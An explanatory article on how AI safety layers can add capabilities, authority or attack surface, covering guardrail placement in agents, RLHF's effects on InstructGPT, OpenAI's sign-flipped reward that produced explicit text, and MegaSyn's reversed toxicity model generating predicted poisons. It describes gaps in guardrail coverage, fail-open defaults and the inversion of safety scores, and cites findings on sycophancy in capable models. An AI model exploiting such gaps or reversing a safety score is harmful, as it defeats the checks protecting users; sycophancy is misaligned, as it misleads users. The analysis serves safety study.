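# When adding a safety layer expands what an AI system can do

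## What a safety layer is and how it can add to a system

A safety layer is a component or training step added to an AI system to reduce some risk. Examples include software that blocks dangerous questions to a chatbot, training that makes a language model refuse them, a dialog box where a person must approve a payment, and a scanner that checks an add-on for malicious code. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), combinations of safety-trained models, input filters, output filters and monitors are increasingly common in research and deployment, though attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate.

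The usual argument for stacking layers is defence in depth, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains as having several protections so that a system can stay safe even when some fail. An extra layer often does no harm, as this argument implies, but sometimes it gives the system, its users or its attackers something they did not have before.

### Why a filter seems only to subtract

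A pure filter either passes an output on unchanged or withholds it, so it cannot add to what a system can produce. Call the system without the layer the base system, and let $B(x)$ be the set of outputs it can produce for an input $x$. If $A$ is the set of outputs the filter allows, users of the filtered system get either an output in $B(x) \cap A$, which the base system could already produce, or nothing. This is true even of a filter that blocks the wrong outputs.

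Many products that people call filters do more than this. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation*, the documentation of one such library, lists what can happen when an output fails a check. The software can log the failure and do nothing else, raise an error, return nothing, delete the offending field or edit the text. It can also ask the model again, adding an automatically written note about which criteria the first answer failed. The new answer comes from $B(x')$, where $x'$ is the original request plus the note, and $B(x')$ need not lie inside $B(x)$.

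Even a safety layer that only blocks content adds a little to a system. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes how the guardrails can replace blocked content with a message. The base system never sent that message, and readers learn from it that something triggered the filter.

The argument gets weaker again for AI agents, in which a language model chooses actions, other programs carry them out, and the results go back to the model for its next choice. Sample code in OpenAI's *Guardrails* includes a check that looks for secret keys in a tool call. If it finds one, it skips the call and returns the text "Remove secrets before calling this tool," and the agent carries on. The check has removed one action, but it has also put the agent in a situation that the base system would not have reached, with a new instruction to act on. Set inclusion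 can't establish whether the next action is safer, so that has to be tested.

The subset argument also covers only a system's outputs. A filter is a program that processes data from strangers, runs on somebody's machine with somebody's permissions, and affects how much work the owner is willing to hand over.

### Where each layer sits on the path of one request

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model, a memory, a set of tools and the environment the tools operate in. Some tools fetch information and others make changes. A customer-support agent that can cancel orders, an example from OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, shows where safety layers go.

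1. The customer types a request to cancel an order. An input guardrail checks it. A guardrail is software that checks or changes what goes into or comes out of a model, and it may use fixed rules or a classifier, which is a model that sorts items into allowed and not allowed.
2. The agent looks up the shop's cancellation policy. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams* places another check here, which filters or rewrites the retrieved text before it reaches the model.
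3. The model selects a next step. Safety training has its effect at this point, without any separate component. Developers have already adjusted the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for example by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers.
4. The model proposes a call to the cancellation tool. A tool guardrail can check the order number. An approval step stops the run altogether: the software records an interruption instead of cancelling anything, waits for a person or a policy to decide, and resumes from the saved state.
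5. The call goes out to the shop's order system. A wrapper may sit in between and inspect the traffic in both directions. Kim and colleagues mention one that enforces manual review and runs checks on tools' descriptions and responses. A sandbox, meanwhile, restricts where the agent's code can run.
6. The agent writes its reply, and an output guardrail allows, edits or blocks it.

Scanners mostly run outside this path. A scanner may check a tool when someone installs it, long before any customer uses it, or check every file that arrives on the machine. Safety plugins are add-ons that a host program loads, and they commonly run with the same access as the host.

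Guardrails can leave parts of a system unchecked. In OpenAI's toolkit, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer. Tool guardrails cover only the custom tools a developer attaches them to, not the built-in tool for running shell commands. By default, the input check runs alongside the model to save time, so the agent may already have used a tool by the time the check detects a problem. In a separate OpenAI guardrails library, if a check failed to run, the system by default recorded no violation and continued, which the documentation called "fail-safe mode".

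One kind of layer also can't replace another. *AgentTrust* (2026), which proposes a checker for agents' tool use, gives the example of Llama Guard, a family of classifiers built from small language models. When Llama Guard classifies a command that wipes a disk, its verdict depends on the surrounding text, not on the deletion being irreversible. A sandbox limits the damage but doesn't judge the command. Training can make the agent's model less likely to propose the command, but trained models still make mistakes, which is a reason to add an external check.

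### Capability, authority and attack surface

When a layer adds something, the something can be of quite different sorts.

A capability is a task that a system can carry out, and a protective feature can add a new one. For example, a word processor that saves old versions of a document to guard against lost work can also use them to show what has changed since March.

Authority is what a deployed system is permitted and technically able to act on, such as files, networks and accounts. *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro's paper on access control, uses the card game Solitaire as an example. The game needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a file. On the widely used operating systems the paper describes, it runs with all of the user's authority. The extra authority doesn't improve the game, but with it the program could search the user's email and sell what it found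 without breaking any of the system's rules.

The attack surface is the set of points at which an outsider can send data to a system, get data out of it or make it run code. (The US standards agency NIST has nearly the same definition in its glossary entry *attack surface*.) Antivirus software is a familiar example of a safety layer that adds to the attack surface. Ormandy (2015), a security researcher at Google, called it "a vast and highly privileged attack surface". Google Project Zero (2016), the company's bug-hunting team, showed that an email could reach a flaw in the scanner used by Symantec and Norton products, even if the recipient never opened the message, because the scanner intercepted every file. A system without the scanner would not have had that flaw. Fortune (2016) counted 17 affected business products and eight for consumers and small firms.

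*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a governance framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, gives each agent one grade for capability, meaning what it can do, and another for authority, meaning how much it may do unsupervised. People often confuse the two because both seem to make an agent "more powerful". The paper draws a comparison with human organisations, where an employee may be fully able to do a job alone and still need sign-off. An agent's capability grade limits how high its authority grade can be but doesn't determine it.

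*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) illustrates how an agent's autonomy can vary separately from its capability. In its example, a user wants help understanding generative AI's effect on the US economy. The request, model, tools and computer stay the same, and only the user's role changes. At the lowest of five levels, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search queries. At the third, the agent makes the plan, carries it out and consults the user along the way. An agent with little capability can also have a lot of autonomy. For example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator can run in the background all day without supervision.

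Miller and Shapiro also distinguish permission, which is direct access, from authority, which includes effects that a program can bring about through others. If Alice may read a file and Bob may not, but Alice sends Bob copies, then Bob has authority to read the file without permission. A safety wrapper can be in Alice's position. If it can read a protected folder and quotes from the folder when it explains a decision to the agent, it gives the agent authority to read those contents, even though an audit of the agent's own permissions would show no change.

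The same three-way split helps diagnose why a system took a damaging action. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a catalogue of security risks for language-model applications, traces such actions to excessive functionality, excessive permissions or excessive autonomy. The first is close to capability, and the other two are matters of authority. An excessive permission is better fixed by revoking it than by retraining the model.

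### What arrives along with the protection

A layer's stated function is to reduce a risk. To do that it has to consist of something, and these are the things that most often come in with it:

- A training signal. To train a model towards safety, developers need a measure of which answers are better, such as people's ratings or a score from a second model. Ratings can reward usefulness along with harmlessness. A score that steers a search away from harmful results can also, with its sign reversed, steer towards them.
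- Code. Guardrails, wrappers and scanners are software with bugs of their own, and their job is to process material that nobody has yet found to be safe.
- Credentials. A layer that inspects an account or stands in front of a tool may need the keys to it. Many agent frameworks, as Kim and colleagues note, guide developers to store such keys unencrypted.
- Visible refusals. From a block message or an error, a sender can work out something about where the line runs. If an outsider's text can set off the block, the outsider may also be able to stop someone else's work.
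- A second version of the model. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had not been in its training set. Anyone with access to the versions before and after can compare them, and the difference carries information about what the developer removed.
- Changed weights. Training has no separate compartment in which to install refusals. It alters numbers that the model also uses for other things, so risks that the training did not target can move as well.
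- A reason to trust the system with more.

Monitoring also adds records. Kim and colleagues point out that more detailed logs of an agent's steps improve detection but also increase privacy exposure, because somebody now holds a fuller account of what the agent handled.

Unlike the others, the reason in the last bullet applies even when a layer has no flaws or side effects, and it gets stronger the better the layer works.

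### The problem of the baseline

Suppose an agent does something harmful in 1 of every 1,000 actions, and its owner allows it 100 actions a day. It then averages 0.1 harmful actions a day. The owner adds a check that cuts the rate to 1 in 5,000, which lowers the average to 0.02. Reassured, the owner now allows 1,000 actions a day, and the average rises to 0.2. The check works as intended, but the agent now causes twice as much harm as before the check was added. In general, if a layer divides the rate of harm by $k$ and the amount of delegated work grows by more than a factor of $k$, total harm goes up. If the extra work is also riskier, a smaller increase is enough to raise total harm.

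People were presumably doing the other 900 actions before, and they make mistakes too, so that isn't yet a reason to remove the check. If staff erred once in every 500 actions, the old arrangement produced 1.9 harmful actions a day in total, and the new one is a large improvement. In that case, there are at least three answers to whether the check made things safer: it did on the same tasks, it did not for the agent as actually used, and it did for the whole operation.

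People may delegate more to an AI system than its safety layer justifies, and how often they do is an empirical question. Outside AI, people sometimes take more risks when they are better protected. For example, researchers have observed drivers following the car in front more closely when their own cars had anti-lock brakes. But this kind of adjustment is usually small compared with the benefit of the safety measure.

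Formal procedures can allow an AI agent more autonomy when a safeguard is added. In Zheng and colleagues' framework, reviewers consider mitigation mechanisms, among other factors, when they decide how much autonomy to allow. At the third of the framework's five levels, an agent may act without explicit approval if its actions are reversible or accompanied by mitigation. This rule is sensible, and it lets an organisation move an agent up a level by adding a suitable safeguard, without changing the model.

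Approval steps can also add to what a system can do, though less deliberately. Frequent prompts wear people out, so designers offer an "allow always" button, which Kim and colleagues describe as persistent authorisation. One click turns a check on each action into standing permission. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), which classified 8,356 risk scenarios for workplace agents, found that keeping a person working alongside an agent also carries a slow risk of deskilling. It links this to an older finding that the more reliable an automated system is, the less people practise the skills they would need if it failed. The count is little evidence of how often this happens, because it covers scenarios rather than actual accidents. Still, the risk makes a reviewer's performance in the first month a poor baseline for the third year.

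When safety layers are stacked, the base system for the second layer includes the first, which complicates comparisons. Kim and colleagues give the example of a sanitiser, a filter that strips suspicious text, which removes safety instructions that a later guardrail relies on. Tests of the sanitiser could correctly show an improvement on a bare model and a loss on the full system.

Each case therefore needs a stated base system for comparison. For safety training, the natural base system is the same model before the training, even if no company would have released it. For a scanner, it is the same machine without the scanner. A classifier that automatically approves an agent's actions has two plausible base systems. The classifier reduces the agent's authority compared with an agent that has no check, but increases it compared with an agent that needs a person to approve every action.

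## Training on human preferences made language models more useful

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people rate highly. Its developers intended it partly as a safety technique, and it also made models much more useful.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) described an early use of the method on language. The stated aim was to move "safety techniques closer to the general task of 'machines talking to humans'". Programmers can't easily write a formula for a requirement such as "don't lie", but people can judge whether an answer meets it, and a model can learn from their judgments. The post also called the work important "both from a capability and safety perspective", partly because reinforcement learning can correct mistakes that training on examples would miss.

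Paul Christiano, one of the developers, explained in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that he wanted to get a basic method working before anyone tackled its harder failures, such as actions that look good to an evaluator but aren't. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and a score

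In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to OpenAI's GPT-3 in a three-step training process and called the result InstructGPT.

First, contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.

Next, the model produced several answers to the same prompt and contractors ranked them. The researchers used the rankings to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. They fitted it so that the scores predict people's choices:

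$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the contractor preferred, $y_l$ is the other answer, and $r$ is the score. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance.

In the last step, the model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the model's weights to raise the scores. The objective comes from Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the paper behind OpenAI's post:

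$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)} \,\right]$$

- $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$.
- $\rho$ is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. For InstructGPT, that means GPT-3 after it had learned from the demonstrations.
- $D$ is the collection of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts from $D$ and answers from $\pi$.
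- $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how much drifting away from $\rho$ costs.

If the new model is ten times as likely as the old one to give an answer, the penalty on that answer is $\beta \log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$. The average penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far $\pi$ has moved from $\rho$.

The penalty is needed because the reward model learned from answers like those $\rho$ gives, and its scores become unreliable for very different answers. In one of Ziegler and colleagues' tasks, which rewarded positive sentiment, optimising the score without a penalty would have produced incoherent text. Even with the penalty, a model learns what raters reward, which may differ from what the developers wanted. OpenAI told raters of news summaries to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and GPT-2 learned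 to copy. The share of summary sentences that did not appear in the article fell from 91.7% to 2.5%. The researchers judged 29 of 30 summaries accurate after training, compared with 6 of 30 before. A bug in the same project reversed the sign of the reward.

### What InstructGPT gained and lost

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. They used a screening test to select people who were good at spotting potentially harmful outputs and sensitive to the preferences of different groups. Most prompts came from customers of OpenAI's API, and more than 96% of the data was in English. The researchers used about 13,000 prompts for the demonstrations, 33,000 for the comparisons and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. A contractor ranked four to nine answers to each comparison prompt. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

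Human raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the raters chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt containing examples of the task. A separate group of raters, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

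Raters were judging answers to customers' requests, so these figures don't show that the small model knew more than one a hundred times its size. GPT-3 often failed to do what the customer had asked. Doing what customers ask is a large part of what makes a model better for a company selling access to it, and the improvement took little computing. The reinforcement learning run for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's original training. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that investing in the alignment of existing models was then more cost-effective than training larger ones.

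The safety results were more mixed. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers more often than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, although the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but it had no advantage without that request. When the prompt asked for maximally biased text, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3. It showed no significant improvement over GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

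One would expect all of this from a model that has become better at following instructions, whatever they are. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that making models better at following users' intentions "also makes them easier to misuse".

The first version trained with reinforcement learning scored lower than GPT-3 on several standard language tests. The researchers recovered much of the loss by mixing in more of GPT-3's original training. The model then scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but still lower on translation and on two reading-comprehension tests, DROP and SQuADv2.

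### New capability or better access to an old one

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes two ways to interpret such gains. Training elicits a capability if the model could already reach the behaviour and only becomes more reliable at it, and creates one if training expands what the model can reach. The paper points out that a higher score after training doesn't show which has happened.

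The RLHF objective seems at first to allow only elicitation. The model that maximises it exactly has the form

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \rho(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training reweights the old model's probabilities by reward, so an answer that had zero probability before training still has zero probability afterwards. But language models give almost every string some tiny probability, and the exponential factor in the reweighting can be enormous. If the old model gave an answer once in a million tries, and that answer's reward is higher than every alternative's by $13.8\beta$, the new model gives it about half the time. Calling this "only reweighting" is correct but not very informative, because users would almost never have gotten the answer from the old model.

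Researchers therefore test what a model could already do before training, given a realistic number of tries. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, it has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries, since $1-0.95^{64}\approx 0.96$. The chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is called pass@k. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) used it to compare models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them when both had many tries. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The model from before training solved all 29 within 64 tries.

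Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, raised the accuracy of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, from 42% to 78% on a set of mathematics problems without further training or repeated tries. They made every answer start with the same two tokens (pieces of text), a full stop with two line breaks and then the word "Okay". The version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%, and its training had made the same opening much more likely. In the model's earlier training data, "Okay" began 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples. When the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" in that data and retrained the model, starting an answer with "Chicken" worked too.

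Other experiments found that reinforcement learning can extend what a model is able to do. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models then solved puzzles with more numbers than those in training, and puzzles whose solutions had new structures. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught models to chain three to five subproblems only if they had already seen examples with two. Without those examples it brought no improvement, even though the models could solve each subproblem separately. In *OMEGA* (2025), it strengthened individual mathematical skills but rarely led to new solution strategies.

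*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes reconciling these results by checking, before training, whether the model can produce a complete solution within a feasible number of tries and whether it can carry out each step when someone else combines the steps. If it can do both, reinforcement learning makes success more frequent. If it can only carry out the steps, reinforcement learning may teach it to combine them, but complete solutions have to turn up often enough during training to earn a reward. If it can do neither, it probably needs other training first. Qu's experiments on three small models support the second case. Models that had mastered every step could still fail to improve, and a modest number of worked examples of combining steps fixed this.

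Most of this research used fairly small models and problems with checkable answers, so it provides only indirect evidence about training with human ratings and little evidence about much longer training runs on the largest models. For InstructGPT, the evidence suggests that training mainly elicited abilities GPT-3 already had. Adding examples to GPT-3's prompt closed part of the gap between the two models without any training. InstructGPT also followed instructions in languages other than English and answered questions about computer code, although both were rare in its fine-tuning data.

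Elicitation can still matter a great deal to users. If a model needs 64 tries to produce the right answer, somebody has to recognise it among the other 63. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how accessible good performance is by the length of the program needed to get it from a model. For the models it examined, further training after the initial stage made that program much shorter. The subset argument about filters doesn't account for this change because it is only about which outputs are possible, not how easy they are to get.

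### Whether the safety work sped up AI

If RLHF made language models easier to sell, it may also have sped up the development of more dangerous systems. Christiano wasn't persuaded by this objection in his 2023 essay, arguing that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, that training on good examples worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed RLHF anyway. His "wild guess" was that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had shortened the time to powerful AI by a few days.

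A critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found this hard to reconcile with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The critic thought RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved since GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because OpenAI had trained it as a conversational assistant and made it easy to use, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He expected that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

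Christiano and the critic disagreed partly because they were counting different things. The critic meant an increase of $10 billion out of a total of $200–500 billion in AI investment, which Christiano was happy to accept. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by 1 to 4 weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought this money would go more directly towards advanced AI than most investment does. Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, and the critic credited RLHF with at least half of its impact.

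Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, then looked like a test of the alternatives to RLHF. Another commentator guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. The critic thought it behaved too badly to be commercially viable, which suggested that the alternatives were not good substitutes. Someone in the thread replied that Microsoft seemed to have trained it poorly. For example, Sydney repeated itself a lot, and other models trained without RLHF didn't. It's hard to tell from one chatbot, and a guess about its training, whether the method was worse or Microsoft used it badly.

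InstructGPT offers a cleaner comparison, which partly supports both sides. Ratings rose when Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on demonstrations alone, as Christiano's argument would suggest, and rose again when they added reinforcement learning. But the dispute depends heavily on how soon somebody else would have done the same thing, which these results don't settle.

Christiano also doubted that holding RLHF back would have been a good way to slow AI down. He argued that people would have underestimated AI for longer, and that progress would have been more abrupt once they caught on. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) thought Christiano was only partly facing up to the consequences of his work. Nielsen argued that AI would have attracted far less attention if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, an earlier Microsoft chatbot that users could easily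 get to do terrible things. Practical alignment work makes AI more attractive to customers, investors and governments, while other developers can remove the safeguards or build systems without them. But practical experiments may also be the only way to learn how to build safe systems, so Nielsen said he was torn. He called this the alignment dilemma.

By 2025, Nielsen was more critical. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) uses RLHF as an example of safety work that companies have a commercial reason to fund. He worries that such work crowds out work that companies have no commercial reason to fund, such as better governance and defences against dangerous technologies. Some readers thought he meant that nobody should align AI. He replied that alignment is one part of making AI safe, and that pursuing one part too single-mindedly can damage the whole. He compared this to a swimmer with weak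 arms, who gains from some strength training but won't reach the Olympics by training like a weightlifter.

### Safety scores that follow general capability

Christiano warned against treating progress on RLHF as automatically progress on alignment. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested a broader version of that worry, that a developer could present a more capable model as a safer one. They collected the results of 26 chat models on a dozen capability tests and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation and served as each model's capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and the models' results on safety tests, which were scored so that higher always meant safer.

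| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' preferences between two models | 62.1% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Power-seeking and harm in text games | −49.9% |
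| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so some well-known safety tests correlated with general capability as strongly as capability tests do with each other. However, more capable models did worse on sycophancy because they were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear.

InstructGPT's clearest gains were in people's preferences and in truthfulness, where Ren and colleagues found high correlations. It did not improve significantly on CrowS-Pairs, a bias test with a low correlation. Winogender, another bias test, doesn't fit this pattern, because InstructGPT also failed to improve on it even though they report a correlation of 75.6%.

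Ren and colleagues also criticise a common defence of alignment research, that it improves how well people can direct a model and not what the model can do. They suggest that many such distinctions make no difference in practice. Their correlations don't establish this, because the models they compare differ in size, data and developer all at once. Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3 before and after the training. People's preference for the model rose sharply while its translation and reading comprehension got worse, so preference and capability can move in opposite directions within a single model.

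## Safety scores that were used in reverse

RLHF depends on a score that separates good answers from bad ones, and many other safety layers contain a similar score. Content filters estimate how abusive a message is, and drug developers use models that estimate how poisonous a molecule would be. People build these scores to avoid harmful things, but anyone who has one can also use it to find them.

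Let $h(x)$ be the predicted harm of an item $x$. A program that avoids harm searches for items with the lowest $h(x)$. If somebody puts a minus sign in front of $h$, the same program searches for items with the highest $h(x)$.

A more accurate safety score makes it easier to find harmful items as well as safe ones. Suppose a score ranks the more harmful of two items higher 70% of the time. Picking the lower-scoring item then gives the safer one 70% of the time, and picking the higher-scoring item gives the more harmful one just as often. If better data raises the score's accuracy to 90%, both methods work 90% of the time.

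This symmetry is exact only for pairs of items. In a search through thousands, the score may serve one user better than the other, because it can be more accurate at one end of its range. A cautious user mostly needs it to be right about the items it rates safest, and a malicious user about those it rates most harmful.

### OpenAI's reversed reward

The sign error in OpenAI's 2019 project happened while Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2 to continue book passages in a happy way. Labellers working through Scale AI read a passage with four possible continuations and chose the most positive one. They had instructions to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. The reward model therefore learned to give happy text high scores and explicit text very low ones.

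When the researchers reorganised some of their code, they introduced a bug that flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, the term that keeps the model close to ordinary language. They noted that flipping the reward alone would normally lead to gibberish.

Their account gives no formula for the faulty objective, but the outcome suggests how the flips combined. If $r$ is the reward model's score and $p$ is the penalty, training was supposed to maximise $r-p$. Reversing the whole expression gives $-r+p$, which rewards the model for drifting into nonsense. Flipping the penalty a second time gives $-r-p$, so the penalty works normally but the score is still reversed.

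Here is an invented example, with invented numbers, for the passage "Maria heard a knock and opened the door."

| Continuation | $r$ | $p$ | Intended: $r-p$ | All reversed: $-r+p$ | With the bug: $-r-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Her sister had come home early." | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| "A man shouted a filthy insult at her." | −3 | 0 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| "Door happily the the door door." | 0 | 5 | −5 | 5 | −5 |

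The first two continuations get no penalty because the model in training is no more likely to write them than the original GPT-2 was. The third gets a large penalty because the original would almost never have written it. The intended objective ranks the sister continuation first, the insult second and the gibberish last. Reversing everything would put the gibberish first, but the bug puts the insult first and leaves the gibberish last, so training favours fluent, offensive text.

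The real model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the starting passage was innocent. OpenAI described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

The labellers had done nothing wrong. Their instructions told them to give explicit text very low ratings, and the bug made training reward the text they rated lowest. The rule against explicit text therefore influenced what kind of bad text the model produced. If the instructions had asked only for happy continuations, the reversed model would presumably have written miserable ones, which would have been a much milder failure.

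The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only once training had finished. They didn't report how long the run took, but the project's training runs normally covered 2 million continuations. They suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any factory worker stop the production line, so that any labeller who saw that the output had gone wrong could stop the training. This works only if labellers see new output during training. They did in some of the project's experiments, but in others they rated only text from the original model and couldn't have noticed a problem like this.

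### A drug-design program that searched for poisons

A later case was deliberate. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals is a small American company that looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases. The organisers of a Swiss conference on technology and the bans on chemical and biological weapons invited it to speak about how people might misuse AI for drug discovery. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, its chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, decided to find out with their own software, MegaSyn.

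MegaSyn generates candidate molecules and scores them with machine-learning models. It normally penalises predicted toxicity, but for this test the researchers made it reward it instead. In under six hours, it produced 40,000 molecules that scored above the researchers' threshold. These included known chemical weapons and many new molecules, some of which the software predicted to be more toxic than a notorious nerve agent. Urbina said the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

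The researchers published their results in 2022 but left out details of the method. King's College London, where one of them worked, presented the paper as a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to discover drugs (*Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons*, 2022).

Nobody made any of the molecules or tested their toxicity in a laboratory. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational methods for designing cancer drugs, points out that the study showed how easily someone can redirect such a program, not how toxic these molecules are. The 40,000 are predictions, and many are probably wrong, because a search for the highest scores tends to pick out items the model overrates. GPT-2 drifted into nonsense for much the same reason when it was trained without a constraint.

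Outside experts disagreed about how much the result mattered in practice. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to achieve what seemed possible in theory. She thought new regulation could be premature without evidence that the technology would help someone develop a weapon. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins, thought generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up weapon development.

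Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* also warned against overreacting. The essay argued that design is only one step, followed by problems with stability, raw materials, manufacturing and regulation. These problems partly explain why AI had not yet delivered miracle drugs, and they would also hinder the development of poisons. An opinion article in The Japan Times (2022) argued instead that computers were unlikely to invent new kinds of weapons because they had not yet proved good at inventing new kinds of drugs.

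The argument in The Japan Times has since become much weaker. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by expert advisers to the organisation that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, notes that several AI-designed drug candidates have reached Phase II clinical trials. The objection about later steps is stronger because it doesn't depend on how good the designs are. But the advisers expect laboratory automation to reduce the need for human expertise, and recommend that the organisation keep monitoring this trend.

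Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, accepted the study as a wake-up call but thought it needed context. They argued that someone who wants a chemical weapon would find a known one easier to make than a new one, and that a new chemical used as a weapon would still fall under the treaty. They added that similar fears about 3D printing had not come true so far. They were sympathetic critics. Several worked at the Swiss laboratory that co-organises the conference, and one, Cédric Invernizzi, also co-wrote the MegaSyn paper.

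### What the toxicity model contributed

The toxicity model was the protective part of MegaSyn, so the important comparison is with the same software without that model. The researchers did not report that comparison, but we can reason about what each part of the software did.

The generator proposed the molecules, and could have done so without any toxicity model. Other models predicted useful biological effects. The company had already used MegaSyn to look for medicines that act on the same target in the body as the nerve agent, so ordinary drug design had also provided some of the guidance for the search. The toxicity model added a way to sort the results. Without it, a user could have ended up with many of the same molecules in a much longer list, with no automatic way to recognise them. Similarly, the usefulness of a language model that solves a problem once in 64 tries depends heavily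 on whether anyone can pick out the right answer.

In OpenAI's case, nearly all of the change in behavior came from the learned score. GPT-2 could already write explicit text, but it had no particular tendency to do so after an innocent passage until training on the reversed reward gave it one.

The data behind the toxicity predictions was public, and similar software was freely available. If Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had never built its toxicity model, a skilled person could have trained a comparable one, so the company's own contribution to the risk looks small. But the public data was also useful for safety, because researchers use it to avoid dangerous side effects. Compared with a world without toxicity research, safety work contributed much more to the reversed search than one company's model did.

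*Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (Campbell, Herington and White, 2026) stresses that accurate toxicity predictions are critical for preventing accidental harm from new compounds. It also warns that precautions can defeat their own purpose if they block research that protects people from more likely or more serious dangers. The case for keeping toxicity models is strong even if some of them can be reversed, so most proposals since 2022 have concerned who can use the models and how.

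### Making a score harder to reverse

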